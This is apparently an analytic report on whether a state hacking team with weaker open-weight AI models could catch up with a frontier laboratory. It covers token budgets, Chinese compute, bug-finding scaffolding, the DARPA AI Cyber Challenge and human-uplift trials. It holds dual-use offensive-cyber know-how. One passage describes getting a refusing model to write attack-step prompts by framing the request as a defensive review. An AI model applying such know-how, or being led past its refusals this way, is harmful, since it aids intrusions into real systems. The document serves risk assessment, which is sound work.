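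A team can move some of the live work offline by building a copy of the target and practising on it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a small budget could improve Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The model solved 58 per cent of challenges from a high-school hacking competition at the first attempt. Eight hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, cost less than $36 and raised its performance by more than 40 per cent relative to that baseline.

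The best method had the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure, which worked better than just trying again. This method only works on a target the attacker can reset. If the target allows only one attempt, the attacker has to improve the model beforehand. Training the model on 33 of its own successful runs helped with similar challenges but used more compute. A laboratory's internal network is also harder to copy than a student puzzle. The attacker can download the same open-source software but has to guess at the configuration, the monitoring and any code the laboratory wrote itself.

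### Where extra tokens stop helping

The exchange rate was based on the assumption that both models gain equally from each doubling, but the evidence from hacking tests mostly favours the stronger model. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at the limit, though a model needed to gain only one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens to count as improving. Newer models solved more tasks and did so more consistently, and both gains were largest on the hard tasks.

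On "The Last Ones", two of the five models levelled off before 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview levelled off near the end of the attack, and Sonnet 4.5 much earlier, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. This qualifies AISI's earlier finding that performance did not plateau. It also matters for the Chinese models, because V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11.

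A model can also use up its budget without getting closer to an answer. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an anonymous "Model E" hit its token limit on about 81 per cent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but a much larger budget hardly improved its results. Wei and colleagues saw one way this happens when their agent got stuck in loops, issuing the same command again and again. Weaker models have failed some tasks at every budget that researchers have tried.

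Irregular proposes using *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, to find the point where a larger token budget stops being worth the money. With a tiny budget almost nothing succeeds, so the figure is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mainly to runs that have already made an unrecoverable mistake. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A state can afford to spend well beyond the budget with the lowest cost per success, but more tokens won't help once the model stops making progress.

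The laboratory can buy tokens too, and only the ratio between the two budgets matters in the formula. The state team therefore has to outspend the laboratory on the same problem. If the stronger model gains more per doubling, the gap widens when both sides raise their budgets by the same factor.

Two findings suggest that a weaker model can sometimes gain more from extra compute than a stronger one. First, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less from splitting a budget into parallel attempts, and Opus 4.6 did worse on command-line tasks when its budget was split. An older model may therefore gain more from repeated attempts, although the experiments didn't involve hacking. Second, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of AISI's longest narrow tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, with only 2.5 million tokens. More compute can hardly improve scores that high,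 so a weaker model with a larger budget can catch up.

Catching up in this way would help the state only where the laboratory had been slow to patch or had not searched some of its systems. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that each added layer of defence reduces what the attacker gains from further effort. If so, the state's tokens would achieve less against a well-defended laboratory than on a test range.

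### Whether a state has enough compute

China, the state whose compute outsiders have studied most closely, has far fewer AI chips than the United States. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei had put off selling its chips abroad because it could not make enough for customers at home.

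One hacking campaign needs little compute compared with what a large Chinese data centre can supply. Epoch AI used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts it at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion and will reach 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December.

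A campaign of 10,000 runs with 100 million tokens each would use a trillion tokens, which would cost $460,000 at GLM-5.2's advertised price. Wei and colleagues' $36 for eight hours works out at about $4.50 per H100-hour. If the full $460,000 went on renting chips at that rate, the campaign would use about 102,000 H100-hours. Horinger could supply that in an hour and a quarter, or in just under three hours at the low end of Epoch's range.

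The conversion is crude because H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, while a model's running speed also depends on memory, and Huawei's chips may handle a given model less well. But even if the chips were ten times less efficient than assumed, the campaign would need only about half a day of one data centre's time. At the efficiency originally assumed, a hundred such campaigns a year would take about five days.

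China also has other sources of compute. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States, though much of this does not run AI. Chinese users also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that draws on the *South China Morning Post*, puts the rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A team hiding an operation would probably avoid foreign clouds for the same reason it would avoid a closed model.

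The hackers could run short of compute if the laboratory spent heavily on its own defence. Suppose it used $100 million worth of tokens, at Opus 4.6's price, to search its systems. A team 10 points behind would need 3.6 times as many tokens to match that search. They would cost about $196 million at GLM-5.2's price and occupy all of Horinger for about three weeks. RAND budgets at most $10 million for a leading state group's ordinary operation, so only a top-priority operation could pay for this. The government could find the chips, but it would have to take them from Chinese companies already short of them, including those that build the models its hackers use.

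## Raising weaker models with expert-built tooling: the IronCurtain bug-finding tests

Extra tokens no longer help once a model stops making progress. Better scaffolding may still help, because it changes what the model has to do at each step. It also lets a team's experts pass on what they know without supervising every run. In May 2026 the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo, in *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, tested how much scaffolding could help weaker models find one difficult flaw.

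### One flaw in four forms

Iozzo compared Anthropic's Opus 4.7 with five open-weight models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and Z.ai's GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. The flaw is in crackaddr, a routine from the mail server Sendmail that reads an email address one character at a time and tracks how much memory it has left. Certain combinations of characters throw the count off until the routine writes past the end of its memory. No single line looks wrong, so a model has to work out how the program's state changes as the routine reads the address.

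The models saw the flaw in four forms:

1. the original source code
2. a rewritten version of the source code
3. a compiled program, which contains machine instructions instead of readable code
4. a compiled program that a tool had deliberately scrambled, with its labels removed

Iozzo first ran the models in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. All of them recognised the original routine, which is well known and was evidently in their training data, so that form is a poor test of reasoning. On the other forms, every open-weight model except GLM-5.1 did much worse than Opus. Kimi and Qwen did not find the flaw in either compiled program, and DeepSeek found it in one.

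The weaker models also took many more turns than Opus and started fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs until it crashes) sooner. They were less inclined to write a small test program that could confirm whether an input triggered the flaw. DeepSeek spent many turns shortening an input that already worked. An experienced researcher could correct habits like these with a few instructions.

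### What the scaffolding adds

Iozzo then ran the models in two versions of IronCurtain, an open-source framework by security researcher Niels Provos. IronCurtain called the models through Claude Code, as before, so the underlying agent stayed the same. With IronCurtain, Kimi and Qwen found the flaw in both compiled programs, but DeepSeek still found it in only one.

In the framework described in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* (Provos, 2026), a coordinating agent decides what to do next and hands each job to a specialised agent, which might map the code or build a test. The coordinator never reads the target's code and relies instead on a journal where the other agents record what they tried and found. Each agent starts with an empty working memory and reads the notes it needs, so a model that performs worse as its text gets longer never has to keep the whole investigation in memory.

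When an agent suspects a flaw after reading the code, IronCurtain's workflow also requires a test that makes the program fail. The tests start with a single function and expand to a complete running system only if necessary. Every model therefore has to perform the check that Iozzo's weaker models tended to skip.

The scaffolding in Iozzo's test also contained written expert knowledge about classes of flaw. All three features come from human researchers, who have learned which mistakes recur in old code, when to stop reading and run something, and which kinds of evidence to distrust, and have written this down in a form that any model can follow. Experts are scarce, but they only have to write the notes once, and an agency can then use them in a thousand runs at the same time.

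### Notes that came close to the answer

One objection is that the added knowledge nearly described the flaw itself. Matching a description to a piece of code is much easier than noticing an unfamiliar mistake. Some of the weaker models found the flaw without understanding it.

Iozzo's view of attackers partly answers this. He treats an open-weight model's raw ability as a minimum, because sophisticated attackers can improve the model by retraining it or in other ways. A state team would certainly write down what its experts know, so a test of what such a team could do should include the notes. The team also doesn't need the model to understand what it has found. A human expert can use an input that crashes the program to see where to look, although somebody has to understand the flaw before turning it into an exploit.

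But every sample in Iozzo's test contained the flaw, so the test couldn't measure how many false leads a model would follow. In real software, where most code is sound, a model working from notes on dozens of kinds of mistake will follow many.

The samples were also small, with ten runs of each scaffolded model on each form, and Iozzo warned about statistical significance. Both compiled programs contain the same flaw, so finding it in both after finding it in neither counts as success on only one flaw. Iozzo picked this flaw partly because it fits in a small amount of code, so the test doesn't show whether a model could have found it in a large program. He also noted that running every model through Anthropic's agent may have slightly disadvantaged the non-Anthropic models.

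### Flaws that nobody knew about

Provos's own work avoids the worry about hints because he was looking for flaws that nobody had reported. His workflow found unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects that had all been through years of fuzzing and security review.

For one search, Provos replaced Claude with GLM-5.1 and left the scaffolding unchanged. GLM-5.1 ran the whole search and found an 18-year-old error in how a widely deployed library calculates the size of a block of memory. It also built a test confirming the type of flaw. Provos's five GLM-5.1 runs used an average of 27 million tokens each, compared with roughly 10 million for a run with Opus or Sonnet. At Z.ai's prices, an investigation with GLM-5.1 cost about $30, in the same range as Sonnet, while one with Opus cost about $150. A state can easily afford the extra tokens the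 weaker model needed.

Stronger models were still useful. To work out how serious the flaw was, Provos switched to Opus 4.7, which he considered better than GLM-5.1 at analysis of that depth, and guided it by hand. A small distilled version of Qwen3.5 couldn't run the workflow at all. Provos concluded that scaffolding only works with a model above some minimum quality, and that open-weight models had become good enough.

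An earlier search also depended on Provos's help. In 1998 he added code to the OpenBSD operating system that contained a flaw in how it handled network traffic. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found the flaw 27 years later, and Anthropic featured it prominently in the model's April launch. Provos pointed an early version of his workflow at the same code. Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw but couldn't confirm it, because the workflow had no way to run OpenBSD. Provos then guided Opus 4.6 through building the tests and used what he learned to improve the workflow. A later search of a media framework still needed some of his guidance to confirm a flaw. Provos may have been the person best placed to supervise the OpenBSD search, so its result is weak evidence of what an ordinary user of the same tool would achieve.

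### A small model on a laptop

*Beyond Fable* describes Nohl's test, for the security consultancy Security Research Labs (SRLabs), of a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B. The model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token and ran on a MacBook. Qwen3.6-35B, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 all reviewed the code of the same two web applications, one for a financial service and one for voting.

| Model | Findings in the financial app | Findings in the voting app |
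|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, on a laptop | 49 | 34 |
| GLM-5 | 49 | 19 |
| Opus 4.6 | 43 | 26 |

These are raw counts, and Nohl warns that equal counts don't mean equal ability. Qwen rated one login check as secure three times, although GLM-5 found real problems with it. Qwen also rated a page that showed ballot results to anyone as low severity, while GLM-5 correctly rated it critical.

The small models did find some flaws that the large ones missed. Qwen found two in the financial app that no other model reported. Gemma 4, another small model, found three, including permission checks that a programmer had disabled in five places. Across both apps, the four models reported flaws in 53 categories. Only two of those categories appeared in all four models' results, though Gemma reviewed only one of the apps.

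A team can also combine models. According to *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 approached ten simulated break-ins so differently that their combined results matched Opus 4.7. The pair had twice the token budget of either model alone.

Qwen followed prompts written by a stronger model. Nohl gave Claude a list of the application's files and a description of its structure, but none of its source code, and had it write a detailed prompt for each step. Claude Fable 5 refuses many hacking requests but wrote these prompts without objecting, since they were for a defensive review. A state team could presumably get similar prompts for open-source software that its target uses. The stronger model's developer would see the request but might have no reason to suspect it.

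### Had the models been pointed at the right code?

Other researchers tried to rediscover flaws that Mythos Preview had found and Anthropic had published. The best-known attempt came from AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the function that contained a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. All eight found it, including one that uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, only one of the eight identified the complete chain of errors, and another labelled the code safe.

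But Fort had already chosen the function and explained how it handled data from the network. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the prompts also hinted at the kind of flaw to look for. After publication, a reader gave the repaired FreeBSD function to one of the models, which still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both the flawed and repaired versions. All six found the flaw in every run, but only one recognised the repaired code as safe every time, and three never did.

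Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested directly how much the narrowing mattered. Semgrep, which also sells security software, gave five models either the whole file or just the flawed function, eight times each, with a simple prompt. From the whole file, none of them reliably identified either flaw. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a third approach. Vidoc named the file, but the model first divided it into pieces, and a separate agent then searched each piece. The results for Opus 4.6 show the difference:

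| What Opus 4.6 received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file (Semgrep) | Named second, after a wrong answer, in 7 of 8 runs | Missed in 8 of 8 |
| Flawed function only (Semgrep) | Found in 8 of 8 | Fully explained in 1 of 8, mostly explained in 7 |
| Whole file, which the model divided up (Vidoc) | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 3 of 3 |

Semgrep and Vidoc graded the answers differently, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, a planning step the model did by itself seems to have recovered most of what the whole-file prompt lost. This worked less well for GPT-5.4, which missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs. Neither model fully reproduced two other published flaws, one in the video software FFmpeg and one in the encryption library wolfSSL.

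Vidoc still chose the file, whereas Fort, in *System Over Model*, scanned all of the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel. His scanner is a single program of about 1,700 lines. For each file, a cheap model writes a short security briefing, searches for flaws and then reviews its own findings several times. Fort used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, and spent less than $100 in total on the FreeBSD scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and all his tests. Anthropic said the thousand runs that found the OpenBSD flaw and several dozen others cost just under $20,000.

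Hundreds of candidates survived the scanner's own checks. Fort used stronger coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated highest. Some proved to be real bugs, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed at least one. Another, about 26 years old, damages memory in the networking code and may be a security flaw. So a weak model can find new flaws without being told where to look, but somebody has to check a long list of candidates. The scanner could reliably detect only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE's full commercial system had found in OpenSSL.

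clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* ran Fort's scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files, one of which contained the 17-year-old flaw. Neither run reported it. Gemma 4 described a safety check that didn't exist, while GPT-OSS-20B found the flaw but then voted to reject it during review. Both misses were partly bad luck, since Gemma 4 found the flaw in all 17 later scans of the file and GPT-OSS-20B kept it in 11 of 14 repeats of the review.

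False alarms were the bigger problem. Gemma's run reported 30 flaws, but only one was real, and it was unrelated to the flaw the researcher was looking for. The researcher added a stage in which the same model had to trace how an attacker could reach each reported flaw. This cut Gemma's list from 30 to 5 and GPT-OSS-20B's from 21 to 4. The researcher also fed the real FreeBSD flaw to the new stage five times, and the stage kept it each time.

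The state team's size would help here, since RAND's top class of attacker has a thousand people. Across the whole kernel, 30 reports from 50 files would become 21,000, or about 3,500 with the extra stage. These figures are probably too high, because network code attracts more warnings than most code, and Fort ended up with only hundreds. But even 3,500 reports, at half an hour each, would take one analyst 1,750 hours, or about a year.

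Together, the reproductions suggest that the gap between models is fairly small for finding flaws. In June, Epoch AI similarly judged that Mythos Preview was a real improvement in exploiting flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear.

### Retraining as a form of tooling

GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 share a base model, the model produced by the long first stage of training on text. They differ in post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems. In Iozzo's test with plain Claude Code, GLM-5 was among the models that did much worse than Opus 4.7. GLM-5.1, also without IronCurtain, matched Opus on every form of the flaw. Iozzo concluded that post-training mattered more than a model's architecture.

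A team with an open-weight model can do its own post-training. For example, it could reward the model for building a test before drawing conclusions, so that the model would no longer need scaffolding to make it do so. Moonshot's experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that training affects bug-finding skills, because leaving out the security data cut the model's odds of exploiting a flaw by more than half.

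It is less clear that hackers could match what Z.ai did. Z.ai's business is training models, and nobody has shown that a better result on one old flaw came from training in security rather than from a general improvement. Some of the skill may also have come from stronger models. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, by Axios (2026), reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested the next version, GLM-5.2, might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to the claim. If it is true, a state team might not be able to repeat the improvement without querying a closed model extensively, which the model's developer could notice.

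### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest comparison of scaffolding took place in August 2025, in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had asked teams to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, and each received $2 million to spend a year improving its system. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial language models, and that the systems ran for about 143 hours.

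Together they found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. The table combines the designs that Zhang and colleagues describe with the spending figures that the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), published in *Trail of Bits' Buttercup wins 2nd place in AIxCC Challenge*. Each team's score is its total spending divided by its cost per point.

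| Team | Design | Language models | Other computing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many independent methods combined | $29,400 | $73,900 | 393 |
| Trail of Bits | Work split into fixed steps, mid-priced models | $21,100 | $18,500 | 219 |
| Theori | AI agents that follow up suspected flaws | $11,500 | $20,300 | 211 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 23 AI strategies in simple scripts | $12,200 | $63,200 | 154 |
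| Shellphish | 53 components, wide range of techniques | $2,900 | $54,900 | 136 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Mostly conventional fuzzing | $1,100 | $38,700 | 105 |
| Lacrosse | Several models coordinated with fuzzing | $600 | $7,100 | 10 |

All seven teams could buy the same models, yet the winner scored almost four times as much as the team in sixth place. Trail of Bits came second. It avoided the most capable reasoning models because its engineers believed cheaper ones would be enough once experts had broken the problem into well-defined parts.

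But engineering explains only part of the ranking. The teams that spent more on language models almost always scored higher, while spending on other computing mattered much less. The rank correlation between spending and score was 0.96 for language models and 0.43 for other computing. Spending was partly a result of design, since a system built around fuzzing has little use for a language model. No team came close to using its $50,000 budget.

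The score also rewarded speed, accuracy and repairs, which a thief doesn't need to make. Newer models do some of what the teams had to build in 2025. GLM-5.1 needed only a general coding agent to match Opus on Iozzo's flaw, so the same engineering might produce a smaller gap between today's systems.

### Whether weak models gain more than strong ones

Scaffolding closes the gap between a weaker model and a stronger one only if it helps the weaker model more. In August 2026, Qian, Zhao and colleagues studied this in *AI4AI at Test-Time* by asking strong models to build scaffolding for two weaker ones, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tasks were unrelated to hacking and consisted of questions about what characters in a story believe or want, including what one character thinks another believes.

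| | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffolding | 49% | 76% | 27 points |
| Scaffolding built by AI (average) | 75% | 87% | 12 points |
| Scaffolding designed by people | 94% | 94% | None |

Scaffolding raised the score of the weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, by 26 points and that of the stronger one, Gemini, by 11. GPT-5.4-mini gained more mainly because it had more errors to correct. Scaffolding removed a similar share of each model's errors, 51 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and 46 per cent for Gemini. The scaffolding sometimes hurt Gemini, which scored below its unaided result in 9 of 20 comparisons, mostly on tasks it already did well.

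The last row is the best case for a state team, because expert scaffolding made the two models equal. But much of the improvement came from replacing the model with ordinary code. In one run that scored 88 per cent, code answered every question. Code is suited to some parts of a hacker's work, such as running tests or tracing whether an attacker can reach a piece of code, but not to noticing a new kind of mistake. Stronger models also built better scaffolding. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 68 per cent with scaffolding it built itself and 88 per cent with scaffolding built by GPT-5.5. A laboratory could use its unreleased model to build scaffolding, while the state team would have to rely on its experts.

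In security tests, the stronger model often gains more from better tooling. When Nohl split one long prompt into several smaller ones, the number of findings rose by 95 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 93 per cent for GLM-5, but by only 42 per cent for the small Gemma model. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini tested eight models in the scaffolding that their security firm, Hacktron, uses for its own work. The models looked for 15 recently repaired flaws in a web application and earned more credit for serious ones. GPT-5.5 scored 49 per cent in OpenAI's general coding agent and 89 per cent in Hacktron's scaffolding. Opus 4.8's score rose only from 43 to 46 per cent, possibly because its safeguards interfered.

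In the same scaffolding, DeepSeek V4 scored 69 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 60. A team with DeepSeek and good tooling would have beaten a defender who ran GPT-5.5 in a general agent, but with equally good tooling the defender would have been 20 points ahead. One of the three critical flaws let an attacker take over accounts without logging in. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found it, while Opus 4.8 and all the open-weight models missed it. Pedhapati and colleagues concluded that there are some flaws a given model can't find, whatever scaffolding it runs in.

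Much of the tooling is also public. IronCurtain, Fort's scanner and the DARPA challenge finalists' systems are all free to download, so a laboratory can start from the same point as the thief. The state team's advantage would be knowledge that nobody else has. An agency with a stock of zero-days and experts years ahead of public research could write notes about kinds of flaw unknown to the laboratory, and Iozzo's results suggest that a weaker model could use them. The laboratory's advantage is having the source code of its own systems. An attacker with only the compiled program faces the forms of the problem on which Iozzo's weaker models did worst.

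## What experts and novices gain from AI: the RAND trials and the NeuroGrid competition

Scaffolding gives a model an expert's knowledge in written form. A state team's experts can also work alongside the model, choosing what to attack, noticing its mistakes and taking over the steps it can't do. Whether that makes up for an older model depends on how human skill and AI combine.

### Replacing skill or multiplying it

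If AI *replaces* skill, the better of the person and the model does the task, so the result equals the higher of their two abilities. If AI *multiplies* skill, the result is the product of their abilities. The table shows both cases using invented abilities of 1 for a novice, 3 for an expert, 2 for an older model and 4 for a newer model.

| | If AI replaces skill | If AI multiplies skill |
|---|---|---|
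| Novice alone | 1 | 1 |
| Expert alone | 3 | 3 |
| Novice with the older model | 2 | 2 |
| Novice with the newer model | 4 | 4 |
| Expert with the older model | 3 | 6 |
| Expert with the newer model | 4 | 12 |

If AI replaces skill, novices gain most, and an expert with the older model does worse than a novice with the newer one. An elite team's expertise then adds less with each new model. If AI instead multiplies skill, the expert gains most and can make up for the older model, scoring 6 against the novice's 4.

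But a laboratory has experts to use its model too. If they are as good as the state's experts and have the newer model, the state loses 4 to 3 if AI replaces skill and 12 to 6 if AI multiplies it. If AI multiplies skill, the state therefore wins only if its experts are better than the laboratory's by a larger factor than its model is worse. Even if AI replaces skill, a weaker model doesn't always hurt the state. Experts with an ability of 5 would score 5 with either model, so the difference between the models wouldn't matter until models exceeded the experts' ability.

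### RAND's trial with chatbots

AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps attackers below the expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. Half worked without AI, and the rest could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. They included three attack chains that participants had to complete from start to finish.

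On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants, some of whom had cybersecurity backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Aguirre and colleagues describe their estimates of how much AI helped people complete whole chains as generally statistically insignificant.

A rough calculation shows how wide the uncertainty is in a trial of this size. If the participants were evenly divided between the two tiers, each comparison involved about 39 people with AI and 39 without. If about half of them finished the chain, the 95 per cent margin of error on each gain would be 22 points either way:

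| | Measured gain | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 18 points | −4 to 40 |
| Technical participants | 5 points | −17 to 27 |
| Difference between the two | 13 points | −18 to 44 |

These intervals depend on assumed group sizes and completion rates, so RAND's own will differ somewhat. But only the bottom row bears on whether AI replaces skill, and the trial is too small to settle that question.

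Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some basic skills or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work at every step. Professional hackers don't need help with either. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either.

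Refusals also held the participants back. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of those who met a refusal needed three or more follow-up messages. A state team running an open-weight model would rarely have this problem, so the trial may understate how much the same level of AI would help such a team.

Che, Poveda and colleagues tested only novices in *Script Kiddie Uplift*. Their 38 participants made 101 attempts at eight hacking tasks, either with code written by mid-2025 models or with only the internet. With the code, they got 0.88 steps further on average (95 per cent interval 0.16 to 1.71). Among people who did tasks both ways, those below the 60th percentile closed 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers. It looks as if AI replaced some of the skill they lacked, although part of the narrowing may be regression to the mean, because people who do unusually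 badly once tend to do better next time even without help.

### The same tasks with agents

Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND released a follow-up in which AI did the challenges by itself. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, ran Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. Participants in the trial had eight hours and a chatbot. The instructions to the agent contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung.

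The trial's small gains therefore reflect what people could get out of a chatbot in 2025 and are out of date as an estimate of what AI can add. If an agent can finish all the challenges, people who could finish none of them gain the most, because AI has replaced skill on these tasks. An open-weight model could probably do the same, since AISI and CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6. Closed models have since improved further. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two newer OpenAI models had beaten the hardest range AISI had built.

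In the follow-up, however, RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves rather than holding a second trial, so they based their claim about novices on how little their instructions contained. One model also saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target. Once every challenge is solved, the test can't show whether an expert with the same agent could have done something harder. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who detect the attack and respond.

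RAND had changed two things at once by using newer models and running them as agents instead of chatbots. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the second change matters. It studied a university hacking contest in which 41 of the 95 contestants worked with an AI assistant for 24 hours on 17 new challenges. The researchers also ran four agent frameworks on the same challenges, each with three Claude models. The best agent cost $96 and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams.

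Tang and colleagues concluded that the contestants were often the limiting factor. Those with more expertise wrote prompts with more technical detail and got better results. Novices gave the assistant too little context, and some kept asking until an answer worked. Skill seems to have increased what contestants could get from a chatbot, but this advantage largely disappeared with agents because the agents wrote their own prompts and chose their own tools.

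Model quality still mattered. Agent design made a large difference with a strong model, but all four frameworks did similarly badly with weaker ones. This counts against the state team, because its experts' skill at directing a chatbot helps less with agents, and better scaffolding couldn't make up for the weakest models.

### Reverse engineering

An attacker without the laboratory's source code has to work out what a compiled program does, which is called reverse engineering. In December 2025 EURECOM, a French research institute, described a study it ran with Arizona State University and the University of Padua. The researchers recruited 24 self-described experts and 24 novices. Each person analysed one program with an AI assistant and another without, so the researchers could compare each person's two results.

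The main measure was how much of the program a person understood per unit of time. AI raised this by about 98 per cent for novices, which brought them up to the experts' speed. Experts showed no statistically significant gain. They recognised standard algorithms two to three times faster with AI but often spent the time they saved on the unusual parts of the program.

AI misled both experts and novices. In about 20 per cent of sessions, participants followed a false idea from the assistant, such as a memory error that didn't exist, and spent up to twice as long on it. Asking the assistant to find vulnerabilities was the only use associated with poorer understanding. Experts were among those it harmed most, and they often pursued a confidently worded suggestion instead of dismissing it.

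People with AI also produced about 66 per cent more notes and names for parts of the code. Names that people wrote themselves were associated with better understanding, unlike those the model supplied. The best performers asked for a summary when they first opened a function and then renamed things by hand. This suggests that experts can learn to use the tool better, so lack of practice may explain some of the missing gain.

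Ten months later, some of the same researchers gave the two programs to AI agents working alone. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) scored nine models on the same seven-point scale, with five runs per program, and compared them with the earlier study's ten best performers on each program.

| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
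| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 3.6 | 2.2 |

A statistical test indicated that the three strongest models scored at most one point below the best people. The models took about 11 minutes per program, while the best people took 75 minutes on the first program and 47 on the second. Experts had little to add to these models' work, at least on small programs.

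Experts would still be useful to a team limited to DeepSeek V4 Pro. The best people scored about three points higher than the model on each program, so the team could match Opus 4.8 by having experts do the analysis themselves. This makes up for the weaker model without relying on AI to amplify the experts' skill, but it takes four to seven times as long, and the experts can analyze only one program at a time. The weaker model would then limit how many systems the team can study more than what it can understand. By July 2026 an agency could avoid these limits by switching to K3.

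Sulmeyer expects AI to expand what states can do in cyberspace mainly by easing this shortage of expert labour. But if a model supplies expert-level work to anyone who runs it, it eases the laboratory's shortage too. The elite team would then be able to take on more targets but would lose some of its advantage over everyone else.

### NeuroGrid

The largest comparison comes from NeuroGrid, a three-day competition that the training company Hack The Box ran in November 2025. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams, counting only teams that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. The challenges covered nine areas of security at four levels of difficulty.

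The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. No AI-assisted team solved three of the others. Across the whole field, though, AI-assisted teams did much better, and Hack The Box's figures show opposite trends for how much they solved and how fast they worked:

| Teams compared | AI-assisted solve rate ÷ human-only | AI-assisted speed ÷ human-only |
|---|---|---|
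| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | – |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

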